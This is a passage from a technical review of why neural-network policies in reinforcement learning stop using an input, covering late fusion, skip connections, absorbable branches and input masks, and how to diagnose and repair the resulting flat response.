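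The layers that combine the inputs can also cause a network to stop using one of them. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces this to neurons that respond to features of several inputs at once, which entangles those features. Training the encoder for the lost input to match the features of an encoder the network still relied on helped separate the entangled features.

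### Why late fusion delays the second input

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that linear networks that fuse their inputs late learn them in two separate transitions, with a plateau in between when they use only one input. Networks that fuse their inputs in the first layer learn both in a single transition.

A small network shows why. Let it predict a label y from two inputs with the output

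v_A·w_A·x_A + v_B·w_B·x_B

The gradients that Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, derive for such a network take a simple form here. The update to w_B is proportional to v_B·e_B, where

e_B = C_yB − v_A·w_A·C_AB − v_B·w_B·C_B

C_yB is the covariance of the label with input B, C_AB is the covariance of the two inputs, and C_B is the variance of B. The first term is what B could explain, and the other two are what the network already explains.

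All four weights start near zero, so the input with the larger covariance with the label grows first. Suppose that this is A. The network then settles near a saddle point where it uses only A, and e_B has fallen to C_yB − C_yA·C_AB/C_A. This is the part of the signal from B that A cannot replace. If all the starting weights are equal and very small, the times at which the network learns the two inputs have the ratio

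t_B / t_A = 1 + (C_yA − C_yB) / (C_yB − C_yA·C_AB/C_A)

For example, let the label be x_A + x_B, where the inputs have variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of ρ. The ratio is then 1 + 3/(1 − ρ²). The network needs 4 times as long to learn B as to learn A when the inputs are uncorrelated, and about 17 times as long when their correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 1, B adds no information and the network never learns it.

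A network with early fusion has the output v·(w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B). Both inputs share the weight v, so once learning from A has increased v, B receives a strong gradient too. The phase in which the network uses only one input lasts longer when the inputs meet deeper in the network.

A network can learn the less useful input first. Suppose the label is x_A + 4x_B, where the inputs are uncorrelated with variances of 9 and 1. Their covariances with the label are 9 and 4, so the network learns A first, even though B explains 16/25 of the label's variance.

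The one-input phase ends with unlimited data unless the inputs are perfectly correlated. It can become permanent when data is limited, because a large network can use accidental details of A to remove the remaining training error before it learns B. This fits the behaviour of Burenko and Vetrov's network, although the theory covers linear networks.

Fernando and colleagues give each encoder its own output and its own loss. At every step, they find the input that is furthest from the best result it could achieve alone and add a multiple of its loss to the joint loss. The neglected encoder then receives a gradient even when the joint network makes few errors.

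These studies all used labelled data, and their numbers do not carry over to reinforcement learning, where starvation can be more severe. However, an agent that keeps collecting experience has less opportunity to memorise a small data set.

### A parallel route for the same input

In the worked example, a direct weight c can carry x to the output alongside the slow pathway v·w. Let v and w start at v₀ = 0.01 and c at zero. The gradient on w is v times the gradient on c, so under gradient flow

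v·w = v₀²·e^(2c)

With the direct weight, the expected reward is about 0.88 by time 10, compared with 0.67 without it. By time 33 the direct weight has reached about 3.0, while v·w is only 0.04.

The slow pathway is therefore starved, but the policy's response to x is not flat, and the reward curve has no plateau. An engineer who measured only the gradient on v and w could wrongly diagnose a fault.

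This protection depends on what the direct route can compute. Suppose the right action is +1 when x is between −1 and 1, and −1 otherwise. A single weight cannot represent that rule. But if most values of x in the training data are above −1, the weight can achieve much of the reward by separating low values from high ones. The direct route then competes with the layers that could learn the full rule.

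### How strong a skip connection should be

Deep networks often provide a parallel route through skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, studied the effect of their strength. They write a layer as

Ỹ = λ·X + O

X contains one vector for each token (a small piece of the input, such as a word). O is what the layer computes from those vectors, and λ is the skip strength, normally 1. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to length 1.

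Without skip connections, the token vectors can all converge to the same vector as they pass through more layers, which is called *rank collapse*. This differs from a flat response because the shared vector may still change when the whole input changes. But a policy that has to pick out one token, such as the name of an object, cannot do so once all the vectors are equal.

Let μ be the total distance of the vectors from their average (the square root of the summed squared differences). Arangath Joseph and colleagues proved that after K layers

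μ(output)² ≥ a^K · μ(input)²  if  λ² − a·(S·C + |λ|)² > 0

S and C are upper limits on the sizes of the two matrices that a layer uses to transform and mix the vectors. The number a is the share of μ² that each layer is guaranteed to preserve, and it must be below 1. The theorem also requires the input vectors to differ by at least a certain amount, which increases with depth.

With S·C = 1, the usual strength λ = 1 guarantees a share of just under 0.25 per layer, or about one millionth after ten layers. With λ = 10, the guaranteed share is 0.83 per layer, or about 0.15 after ten layers. These are worst cases, and much smaller strengths prevented collapse in practice.

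Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, connect the same parameter to gradients. Suppose each layer's own computation multiplies the gradient by 0.1. Across ten layers, the gradient shrinks to a ten-billionth of its original size. A skip connection of strength 1 raises each factor to 1.1, so the gradient does not shrink, if we ignore normalisation. Their tutorial writes the condition above with λ²/2 in place of λ². That would keep a below 0.5, which contradicts their statement that a can come arbitrarily close to 1.

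Arangath Joseph and colleagues tested trained models on 32 passages from Wikipedia. They removed the gates from Mamba-2, a language model with 2 billion parameters and 64 layers, and added skip connections of various strengths (λ). The vectors collapsed when λ was small and even when it was 1, but not at larger positive or negative values. They did not collapse when the model kept its original gates. The vectors in Albert, a Transformer, also collapsed when λ was close to zero, despite normalisation.

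The researchers changed λ after training, without letting the models adapt, and measured the vectors rather than the gradients. Models that learned λ during training performed about as well as those with λ = 1, and sometimes better. A stronger skip connection also does not guarantee that collapse is prevented at unlimited depth. In their two-token example, the vectors eventually collapse for every λ above −3/2.

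Creus Castanyer and colleagues used extra connections that helped to raise scores in reinforcement learning. However, the idea that a parallel route keeps a network responding to a particular input is still an inference from the mathematics.

### An extra branch that the main branch can absorb

Engineers sometimes add a branch to a policy for training and remove it afterwards. *Action Shaping* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is safe. This matters here because a branch can lose its gradient harmlessly, when the rest of the network has learned to do what the branch did.

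Their policy has a trunk that turns the state s into features z(s). A base head computes an action from the features, and an extra head computes an adjustment to it:

action = f( μ(s) + α·h(s) ),  with μ = W_μ·z + b_μ and h = W_h·z + b_h

The function f keeps the action within its limits, and α is a learned gate. The product α·h is called the *offset*. After training, the extra head is deleted and the policy acts on μ alone.

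The extra head's weights start at zero and the gate starts at a random value between −0.01 and 0.01. Even a tiny non-zero gate lets the head start learning, but if the gate also started at exactly zero, neither it nor the head would ever receive a gradient, as at the zero saddle of the worked example.

Chen and colleagues used TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that improve the policy through a learned estimate of each action's value, on 20 simulated control tasks. The gate rose early in training and then fell back toward zero, although the objective did not penalise it. Deleting the extra head at the end lowered a normalised score by only 0.006 with TD3 and 0.001 with SAC. These figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. Training with the extra head raised TD3's score by 0.077.

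The timing of the deletion matters. On six of the tasks, Chen and colleagues deleted the head at four points during training.

| When the head was deleted | Loss of score, TD3 | Loss of score, SAC |
|---|---|---|
| While the offset was rising | 0.015 | −0.003 |
| At its peak | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Just after the peak | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| At the end of training | 0.017 | −0.012 |

The offset therefore did useful work for a time. By the end, the base head could do that work without it.

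### Why the gate closes

The gradient on the gate indicates whether slightly more of the offset would improve the actions. As the base head improves, this gradient shrinks, so the gate stops rising, and a second effect makes the gate fall.

Both heads are linear and read the same features, so the policy depends only on the combined weights W_μ + α·W_h. For any number q, we can change W_μ to W_μ − q·W_h and α to α + q without changing any action. For example, if the base weight W_μ is 1, the extra weight W_h is 2 and the gate α is 0.3, the total is 1.6. A base weight of 1.6 with a closed gate (α = 0) gives the same total. All such settings form a line along which the loss is constant, which Chen and colleagues call a *flat line*.

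Noise moves the policy along this line, although exact gradients do not. Random changes to the extra head's weights alter the actions only when the gate is open, so the loss is least sensitive to noise when the gate is closed. Noisy training tends to drift toward such insensitive points.

For an idealised case with squared error, fixed features and random noise in the labels, Chen and colleagues derive the speed of this drift:

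dα/dt = −r·α·(m·F − P) / (1 + N)

Here r depends on the step size and the noise, m is the number of action values, F is the summed mean square of the features, P is the mean squared output of the extra head, and N is the sum of its squared weights. For a small head, the ratio of the gate's closing rate to the rate at which the head's weights shrink is roughly the number of those weights. With 256 features and six action values, the gate closes about 1,500 times faster.

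The experiments followed this pattern, although they used Adam and a learned value estimate, which the derivation does not cover. On the six tasks, the gate fell by a median of 98 percent from its peak, while the head usually kept more than half of its size. As predicted, the gate also closed sooner when training was noisier, with batches of 64 closing it before batches of 1,024 in five of six comparisons.

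### Seven versions of the experiment

To find out what absorption requires, Chen and colleagues trained seven versions of the policy on the six tasks. They measured how much of the peak offset remained at the end and how much performance dropped when they deleted the extra head. In cells with two values, the first is for TD3 and the second for SAC.

| Version | Share of the peak offset left | Loss of score after deletion |
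|---|---|---|
| Standard: both heads linear, with a shared trunk | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| No gradient from the extra head to the trunk | 0.06 | 0.0004 |
| Extra head with its own trunk | 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.22 / 0.55 |
| Base head and trunk frozen | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| Extra head with a hidden layer | 0.58–0.68 / 0.74–0.83 | 0.44–0.78 |
| Base head with a hidden layer | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.38 / 0.35 |
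| The same, plus a linear path in the base head | 0.012 | −0.0002 |

The last row gives the median share and the interquartile mean of the losses, and the losses for the frozen base come from all 20 tasks. The other entries are averages.

The base absorbs the offset only if training can change the base's output weights and those changes can reproduce the offset exactly. A base head with a hidden layer can closely approximate a linear offset, but its gate stayed open until Chen and colleagues added a linear path. This is the strongest evidence for the condition because the two versions differ only in that path. Even after three million training steps instead of one million, a nonlinear extra head retained 73 percent of its peak offset.

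The frozen version shows that the base has to be trainable, but it exaggerates how much performance would drop in practice if the extra head were removed. Chen and colleagues froze the trunk and the base head at their random starting values, so the base alone scored only about 0.01. If the frozen base had already been competent, removing the extra head would have lowered the score less.

Absorption was also often incomplete. Within a million steps, the offset fell to a tenth of its peak or less in 7 of the 20 tasks with TD3 and in 13 with SAC. Deleting the head reduced performance by almost nothing in those tasks and by about 0.03 in the others.

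### What a closed gate means

Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases by how the gate changed. If the gate rose and returned to zero, the base now does what the branch did. If it rose and stayed open, the branch still contributes, and deleting the branch can lower the score. If it never rose, the branch never contributed.

With PPO, the gate stayed within 0.05 of its starting value in 90 of 100 runs, and deleting the head changed nothing. PPO estimates the value of states rather than individual actions, so the gate receives a gradient only through the actions the policy samples.

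The training history matters because absorption and starvation can look the same at the end of training. In both cases the gate is near zero, the branch behind it gets almost no gradient, and deleting the branch hardly reduces performance. After absorption the policy still computes the same function of the same input, so losing the branch does no harm, whereas after starvation no part of the network computes the response that the task needs.

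The size of the extra head's weights is not enough to answer the question, because those weights shrink long after the gate has closed. Even a large offset may barely change a saturated action, so Chen and colleagues recommend measuring the offset's effect on the action.

Their two heads receive the same features. If only one branch of the network receives an input, such as a damage signal, the base has no weights that can reproduce that input's effect. Closing the gate on that branch cuts off the input.

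### When closing a pathway is right

A policy should cut off an input that the task does not need. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) let a policy learn which inputs to switch off. They multiply each input by its own gate, σ(θᵢ), before it enters the policy and value networks. Each gate starts at 0.5 and does not depend on the state.

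They tested this mask on 12 simulated control tasks with 40 added inputs that had no effect on the reward or on the useful parts of the state. Half of the added inputs were random noise and half were calculated from the agent's last action. These distractors clearly lowered the scores of SAC, TD3 and PPO. Averaged over the tasks, the mask recovered much of the lost score for all three algorithms, bringing their scores closer to those of an agent that received only the useful inputs.

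A regression example shows why irrelevant inputs slow learning even with unlimited data. The target is m·x + c, and the irrelevant input d is uniform between 0 and 1. Because d averages one half, the network can use it to fit part of the constant c, and it then has to unlearn this. According to the update equations, the slowest part of the error shrinks about 15 times more slowly than it would without d. Subtracting the average from d would remove this particular cause of slow learning.

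With the mask, the update to the distractor's gate g is proportional to

−w_d·g(1 − g)·(w₀/2 + w_d·g/3 − c/2)

where w₀ is the learned constant and w_d is the weight on d. If w_d is positive and the network relies on d too much, the bracket is positive and the gate closes. The factor g(1 − g) then approaches zero, and the gradient on w_d, which contains g, does too. The gate therefore tends to stay closed.

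The same property is a risk for an input the task needs. Senapati and Hanna found that if the sigmoid was too steep, the mask could strongly favor the wrong inputs. On an easy reaching task, most gates ended close to 0 or 1, with the useful inputs on and the distractors off. On a harder swimming task, the gates stayed between 0 and 1, not close to either, but still ranked the useful inputs higher.

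The mask worked when it learned from either the policy's loss or the value network's loss, but when one mask learned from both, returns fell almost to zero. The distractors were always irrelevant, so the experiments do not show how the mask treats an input that matters only rarely, such as the goal in the T-shaped maze. Because the mask cannot vary between states, it would have to leave the goal switched on along the whole stem for the agent to use it at the junction.

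### The four designs compared

None of these studies compares all four designs on one task. For the single pathway, removing the bias restored learning in small reinforcement-learning problems, while the effect of starting weights comes from calculation. For a competing pathway, Ye and colleagues varied whether an easier input was present, but the drop from 74.4 to 2.6 percent comes from labelled data. Chen and colleagues tested the absorbable branch in reinforcement learning. The prediction for a parallel route still needs a test that gives one neglected input a direct connection and changes nothing else.

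| Design | Expected behaviour | Reward curve | Possible recovery | Evidence in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pathway and a bias | A constant action first, and a response to the input late or never | Levels off at the value of the best constant action, then may rise again | Sample the rarer right action more often, or weaken the bias | Direct in small problems, inferred for large networks |
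| Competing pathway with another input | The policy follows the easier input | Levels off where the easier input stops helping, possibly near the maximum | Add cases in which the inputs disagree, or train the neglected pathway separately | Direct for images against text, inferred for the loss inside an encoder |
| Parallel route for the same input | The policy responds through the shorter route, and the longer one may stay weak | Rises without a plateau if the shorter route can express the response | Usually unnecessary, otherwise as for a competing pathway | Inferred |
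| Extra branch that the main branch can reproduce | The gate opens, then closes as the main branch takes over | Does not drop if the branch is deleted after absorption | Unnecessary after absorption; before it, keep the branch and continue training | Direct with TD3 and SAC, while the branch stayed inactive with PPO |

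## Detecting a flat response and restoring the gradient

A tiny gradient or a closed gate can mean that a network is ignoring an input it needs, or that another part of the network already processes that input. An engineer therefore has to find out how the input affects the policy's actions before choosing a repair. Tests on the trained policy take less compute than tests that require new training runs.

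### Changing one input at a time

The most direct test for a flat response is to record situations the agent actually meets, vary x across its realistic range in each one while keeping everything else fixed, and compare the action probabilities. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same idea for images, where blurring a small area and measuring the change in the output shows how important that area is.

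*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) used this test on agents with added modules that output, among other things, the agent's confidence. The confidence output had hardly varied in training, with a median standard deviation of 0.0024 across 20 runs. Shifting it by 0.5, about 200 times that amount, changed the action probabilities by a KL divergence of less than 0.00001, so the policy barely responded even when the signal changed substantially.

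Ignoring the modules' output may have been reasonable, since it only repackaged observations the agent already had. A sweep measures only whether the policy responds to an input. To test whether it should respond, the engineer can take pairs of situations that differ only in that input, force each action in both, and check whether the better action changes.

The policy's behaviour on combinations of inputs that never occur in practice means little. Saturation can also hide a response. If changing x lowers an output's score from 10 to 8, the action probability falls only from 99.995 to 99.97 percent, so it helps to record the raw scores too.

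A flat result can also come from a programming error. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, describes a setting that was meant to remove an input but never reached the training environment, so the comparison would have trained two identical agents. Maass found the error by building the environment exactly as the training run does.

### Shuffling or removing an input

Shuffling swaps the values of x between recorded situations, which keeps each value realistic but removes its relation to the situation. If the reward stays the same, the policy gains nothing from x in those situations. If x matters in only 1 percent of them, the average reward may barely change, so the engineer should also check that 1 percent separately.

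Removing an input from a trained policy tests whether that policy relies on it. Testing whether a policy can learn without the input requires training a new one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained an agent to solve equations step by step. One of its actions substitutes a new variable, as in completing the square. Blocking that action after training reduced accuracy from 81 to 0.4 percent. The agent had never practised without the action, so the drop shows that this policy relied on it, but not that an agent trained without it would fail.

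How much an agent needs an input can depend on the task. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), agents learned to control drag in a physical flow experiment. Without flow measurements, they showed little systematic improvement when the goal was to increase drag, but they still learned good policies, though with more variation, when the goal was to reduce it.

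### Cross-scoring a language model's reasoning

Language models need a different version of the shuffle test, because their reasoning can vary in wording without depending on the prompt. Wang and colleagues use *cross-scoring*, in which they take the reasoning the model wrote for each prompt and calculate the probability the model assigns to it under every other prompt in the batch.

Suppose a model writes 20 tokens of reasoning for each of three prompts. The table gives the log-probability of each text under each prompt.

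| Reasoning written for | Under prompt A | Under prompt B | Under prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −26 | −25 |
| B | −27 | −22 | −24 |
| C | −24 | −21 | −23 |

*Retrieval accuracy* is the share of texts that score highest under their own prompt. Here it is two out of three, because the text for C fits prompt B better. If the reasoning did not depend on the prompt, accuracy would be at chance, which is one in three here and 1.56 percent with 64 prompts. Wang and colleagues' standard setup used only eight prompts per batch, so chance was 12.5 percent.

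A second measure uses the size of the differences. For a text of length n written for prompt i, with log-probability Lⱼ under prompt j and P prompts in all, it is

[ Lᵢ − log( (1/P)·Σⱼ e^(Lⱼ) ) ] / n

The values are 0.054 for A, 0.048 for B and −0.054 for C, and their average is 0.016. If template collapse were complete, every row would contain three equal numbers and the measure would be zero.

This measure cannot exceed log(P)/n, where P is the number of prompts and n is the number of tokens in the reasoning. With 64 prompts, the limit is 0.042 for 100 tokens of reasoning and 0.010 for 400. The measure can therefore rise just because the reasoning gets shorter, a problem that retrieval accuracy doesn't have. Wang and colleagues saw reasoning shorten in all eight environments they checked.

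In their training runs, retrieval accuracy fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the output's format did not reveal the fault, because runs with low mutual information could still have nearly perfect formatting. The +0.39 correlation with final performance mentioned earlier (against −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy) is for a version of the second measure that also divides by the spread of the scores.

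A correlation of +0.39 allows many exceptions. On Sokoban, a run that selected training prompts by reasoning length had a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 but solved only 16 percent of puzzles, while another run had an accuracy of 0.36 and solved 45 percent. Reasoning that only repeats details from its prompt would be easy to match to that prompt without being useful. Cross-scoring also takes computation. With eight prompts and 16 attempts at each, the model has to score each of 128 texts under all eight prompts, for a total of 1,024 combinations.

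### When the information takes another route

Removing a part of an agent shows what that part contributes only if nothing else carries the same information. In Maass's study of simulated machines, for example, each machine chooses among eight classes of work, one of which it cannot tolerate. An incident in that class makes further incidents about 14 times as likely, and the third incident destroys the machine. The agent can sense damage when it happens, and a memory module records which work caused it.

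The memory module looked essential when Maass trained the network with PPO, which learns by gradients, but not when he trained the same network by cross-entropy search, which tries many settings of the weights and moves toward those that score best, without using gradients. With PPO, the full agent lost 15 percent of its machines and the agent without memory lost 53 percent. With cross-entropy search, agents without memory lost no machines and scored 0.948, the same as the full agent.

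The agent's observation included its previous action. According to Maass, the policy could use its choice of work to record what to avoid, then read that choice back at the next step. Maass prevented this by zeroing the previous actions in the observation.

| Agent | Training | Machines lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, previous actions hidden | Gradient | 46% | 0.639 |
| Memory, previous actions hidden | Gradient | not given | 0.791 |
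| No memory, previous actions visible | Gradient-free | 0% | 0.948 |
| No memory, previous actions hidden | Gradient-free | 0% | 0.948 |

The memory module again made a large difference under gradient training, but closing the route changed nothing under gradient-free search. Maass concludes by elimination that the agent used the damage signal, which reflects the work the agent has just done. No experiment removed this last route without also removing the agent's ability to sense damage, so this explanation is still an inference.

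The gradient-trained agents that could see their previous actions had lost 53 percent of their machines, so they seem to have made little use of that information. The network could represent the solution, but gradient training did not find it. The same removal test therefore gave opposite results depending on how the agent learned.

Another weakness of retraining without an input is that the new policy may learn a fixed schedule that recovers much of the reward the input provided. Maass shows this in a 100-step task where heavy work earns more reward than light work but becomes harmful after a hidden time, and a signal indicates when that time has passed. Using the signal scores 27 to 30 points more than always doing heavy work. It scores no more than the best fixed switching time when the hidden time is the same for everyone, and 9.9 points more when the hidden time varies most. A small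 loss after retraining may therefore mean that the new policy has learned a substitute for the input, even if the original policy relied on it.

The task also has to allow a difference to show in the results. In one of Maass's simulations, 91 percent of the protected robots were still working when the simulation ended, compared with 4 percent of the unprotected ones. The early cut-off hid most of the benefit of protection until Maass extended the simulation.

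### Measuring the gradient of each pathway

If the policy ignores an input it needs, the engineer should next measure the gradient on each pathway's weights. They should record the reward gradient separately from those of the KL penalty and entropy bonus, before the optimiser rescales them. They can then find where the signal disappears by checking the gradient's four factors: advantage, output slope, connection, and activity inside the pathway.

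The size of one batch's gradient can mislead, because random noise has a size even when the true gradient is zero. If g₁ and g₂ are gradients from two independent batches, with the policy held fixed, then

E[ g₁ · g₂ ] = ‖g‖²

where g is the true gradient. The noise in the two batches is unrelated, so it averages out of the product. A pathway with large single-batch gradients but a product near zero receives mostly noise.

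Counting dormant units is a weaker test. *PRIME* (2026) resets unresponsive units in networks that control drones for emergency communications. When resets were less frequent, the share of dormant units rose from about 20 to 38 percent, with no measurable loss of performance. In O'Keeffe's equation solver, failed runs had no dormant units.

### Checking what the encoder still holds

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activity of one layer of a network. If it succeeds, the information reaches that layer, and the fault is probably later in the network. If it fails, the encoder may have lost the information, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

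An untrained copy of the network is a useful control for a probe. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), probes on the part of a robot policy that generates actions scored 0.997 to 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes on an untrained network scored 0.51, so training had made the information readable. If both networks had scored highly, the probes might only have been detecting features obvious in the raw input.

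O'Keeffe's study shows that a sound encoder reveals little about the policy. The large version of the task had 10,000 training equations, most of them from four families that need a change of variables and the rest ordinary equations. Runs with the same code and settings either learned the task, with test accuracies between 27 and 91 percent, or stalled at 10 percent or less.

O'Keeffe compared the encoders of a successful run (81 percent) and a stalled one (3 percent). In both, equations from the four harder families formed clean, separate clusters. But stalled and successful runs had learned different things in training. At least 85 percent of the equations the stalled runs solved were ordinary ones, while the successful runs solved all four harder families about equally often.

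This points to the layers that choose actions, but the clusters are weak evidence. They show only that the encoder distinguishes equation families, which have visibly different structures, and it may still lack information needed to pick the next step. O'Keeffe describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Most failures on the ordinary equations were short loops, such as repeating one action. That does not prove a flat response, because a policy that always takes its most probable action will repeat any action that leaves the equation, and therefore its input, unchanged.

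### Looking at runs one by one

When some runs succeed and others fail, the average score may not describe any of them. O'Keeffe trained eight runs with a modified training schedule. Six scored between 69 and 91 percent, and two stalled. The average was 63 percent, which none of the runs scored.

A few runs can also miss the problem. If 40 percent of runs stall, three runs will all succeed 22 percent of the time. All of the first three runs with the modified schedule succeeded, and the two stalls appeared only when O'Keeffe added five more.

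Even successful runs can differ in what they learned. When Maass and Janzen changed the bricklayer's starting effort, four runs escaped the usual schedule, but one of them ended with almost no effort late in the career and another kept oscillating. Using the same random seed for two settings doesn't remove all the noise, because parallel training may not be fully repeatable. When O'Keeffe repeated identical runs on the smaller task, the results differed for this reason by 8 percentage points on average and 25 at worst.

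### Matching the repair to the cause

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models, recommends turning experiments into a table that links symptoms to causes and notes how strong the evidence is for each entry. Several entries here are hypotheses to test, because they rest on small models or calculations.

| Likely cause | Finding that points to it | Repairs to try |
|---|---|---|
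| Equal rewards | Attempts at one prompt nearly all earn the same | Larger groups, reward-variance filtering, rewards for partial progress |
| Saturated output | One action has a probability near 1, but forced alternatives sometimes earn more | Bias initialisation, a confidence report in place of a gate, a reset of the output layer |
| Weak connection | The output weight or gate has been near zero from the start | Larger starting weights, rescaled inputs, a direct connection |
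| Competing pathway | Most failures occur where two inputs disagree | Hiding the dominant input, gradient adjustment, spectral decoupling |
| Regularisation | An earlier checkpoint responded to the input | A weaker entropy bonus, reward-variance filtering |
| Uninformative input | A message or memory barely varies | A separate loss for the part that produces it |
| Absorbed branch | Gate readings rose and fell, and the policy still responds | None |

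### Starting values and input scale

Changing the starting values is easy, but it works only if training doesn't push the policy straight back. Training did push it back in most of Maass and Janzen's bricklayer runs. Kumar and colleagues recommend starting an auction policy with bids high enough to win sometimes, which requires only a rough estimate of a good bid. Setting only the output bias to produce such bids gave mixed results, and some runs still earned nothing.

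PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* warns that an input ranging from −1,000 to 1,000 can dominate one ranging from −1 to 1. For a direct weight c on input x, the gradient on c is proportional to x, and so is the effect of a given change in c on the output. Under plain gradient ascent, an input 1,000 times larger therefore changes the output a million times faster. Rescaling both inputs to the same range removes this advantage.

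### Extra losses on the neglected pathway

An auxiliary loss can train a pathway before the reward does. The speaking and listening losses for communicating agents are the strongest earlier example. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) adds an auxiliary loss for models that answer questions about images. The model attempts each question several times, and the loss uses the attention pattern of the best attempt as a target for the others.

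The added loss improved on ordinary GRPO, but picking the target attempt at random lowered the average score. Making the loss five times weaker or stronger lowered the score by about 2 points, though both versions still beat GRPO. Applying it to many layers instead of the last one caused larger drops. Tuning the loss will therefore probably take some runs.

The loss also has to train the part of the network that is at fault. In O'Keeffe's stalled runs, the encoder already separated the equation families, so a loss that trains the encoder to recognise them would probably change little. A loss on the action layers would be better.

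### Hiding the dominant input

When a competing pathway causes the starvation, the engineer can hide its input in a random share of training cases. In the earlier two-input example, suppose training replaces the easy input y with zero in a fraction d of cases. While the response to x is still weak, the gradient that strengthens it is

(1 − d)·σ′(U) + 0.25·d

where U is the weight on y. At U = 5 this is 0.0066 without hiding and 0.031 with d = 0.1, almost five times as much. The policy cannot be certain in the cases where y is missing, so the slope there stays high.

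A numerical solution shows the effect over a whole run. With starting weights of 0.01 in the pathway for x, the time until x outweighs y falls from 94 to about 50. With starting weights of 0.0001, it falls from 3,100 to about 180.

Hiding y lowers the reward during training, because the policy has to guess in those cases until it has learned x. Hiding y also does harm if x alone cannot determine the action, since the policy then practises on cases it cannot solve. In their image experiments, Ye and colleagues got most of the visual improvement when only a third of the questions required the image, which suggests that y may not need to be hidden most of the time.

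### Staged training

The engineer can also hide y completely at first and add it back later. The pathway for x then learns without competition and has a head start when y returns. Adding y late is risky if the task depends on combining the inputs.

Another form of staging changes which tasks the agent practises. O'Keeffe's modified schedule chose each class of equation with a weight proportional to

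recent progress + 2·√(log T / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has practised that class and T is the total. The second term brings back neglected classes. Six of eight runs succeeded, compared with three of five under the ordinary schedule. This difference could easily be chance. O'Keeffe estimates that a reliable comparison needs at least 20 runs per schedule, and each run took 20 to 30 hours on one processor core, so the comparison would take 800 to 1,200 core-hours.

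Other changes in the study did worse. Because the stalled agents repeated actions, O'Keeffe tried subtracting reward for repetition, but this penalized a symptom without helping the agents learn what to do instead. On the large task, only one of six runs with that penalty alone succeeded. On the smaller task, the penalty lowered accuracy in all three matched runs, and removing it from the full system raised average accuracy from 49 to 89 percent.

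### Resets

A reset replaces some or all of the learned weights with fresh starting values. This can restore a lost gradient, because a fresh output layer is not saturated and fresh units are active. *AltNet* (2025) notes that resets also cause an immediate drop in performance, and it uses two networks to reduce that drop. One acts while the other learns from the same experience, and the second takes over when the first is due for a reset. This method requires training both networks.

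Resetting fewer units is less disruptive, provided the method picks the right ones. *PRIME* resets only units that look silent by both a forward and a backward measure, and its performance hardly depended on how often it reset them. A version that used only the forward measure did worse with frequent resets.

The timing of resets may matter as well. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that store and reuse past experience in noisy environments. The network's ability to learn dropped after each reset, but by less each time, and with resets alone the drops eventually became negligible. With layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, some drop remained after every reset. If early training does the most damage, it would make sense to reset often at the start and less often later.

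A full reset does not remove the cause of a stall. If 40 percent of runs stall, the chance that a first run and two independent restarts all stall is about 6 percent, and each restart takes a full run unless the engineer can recognise a stall early. In O'Keeffe's study, the share of solved equations from each class might serve as an early sign of a stall.

### A worked diagnosis

In the warehouse example, the robot can identify a parcel by its label, x, or by the colour of its box, y. The colour is right 90 percent of the time. The robot chooses between two actions with the two-input policy above. The starting weights in the label's pathway are 0.0001, the learning rate is 0.01, and the gradients are exact. After about 20,000 steps the average reward has levelled off at 0.895, and the engineer wants to know why it is not closer to 1.

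Changing the label while the colour stays fixed moves the action probability by only 0.004 percentage points, whereas changing the colour moves it from 99.3 to 0.7 percent. Shuffling the labels leaves the reward at 0.895, while shuffling the colours lowers it to 0.5. The engineer then separates the parcels by whether label and colour agree. The robot is right 99.3 percent of the time when they agree and 0.7 percent when they disagree, which shows that it ignores the label even though it needs it.

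The gradient on the label's weights is about 0.0003, compared with 0.005 for the colour's weight. The advantage is large enough, since the rare correct action on a misleading parcel beats the policy's average there by 0.99. The label's gradient is small because the slope of the output has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0066 and the label's output weight is only 0.05. A probe on the label's pathway recovers the label perfectly, as it would have before training, so the information is present but barely reaches the output. In other runs that started with weights of 0.01, the label already outweighs the colour. These results suggest that the colour's pathway came to dominate the output because the label's connection started too weak.

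The engineer can now compare repairs by solving the same equations from this point.

| Repair | Further steps until the label outweighs the colour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290,000 | – |
| Hide the colour in 10% of cases | 15,000 | Training reward first falls by about 0.04 |
| Reset only the colour's weight | 3,000 | Reward first falls from 0.895 to 0.5 |
| Reset all weights to their original values | 310,000 | Reward first falls to 0.5, and the same delay follows |

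Resetting only the colour's weight is fastest because it keeps the label's weights, which have already grown about 500-fold, so the policy learns to use the label sooner once the colour no longer dominates. If the robot has to keep working while it learns, hiding the colour in some cases is safer. In a larger network, the engineer would reset the layers that process the colour, and sampling noise would change the timings.

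After the repair, the engineer repeats the sweep and checks the parcels whose label and colour disagree. The robot gets half of these parcels right when the two inputs have equal weight, so training should continue until its accuracy on them approaches 100 percent.
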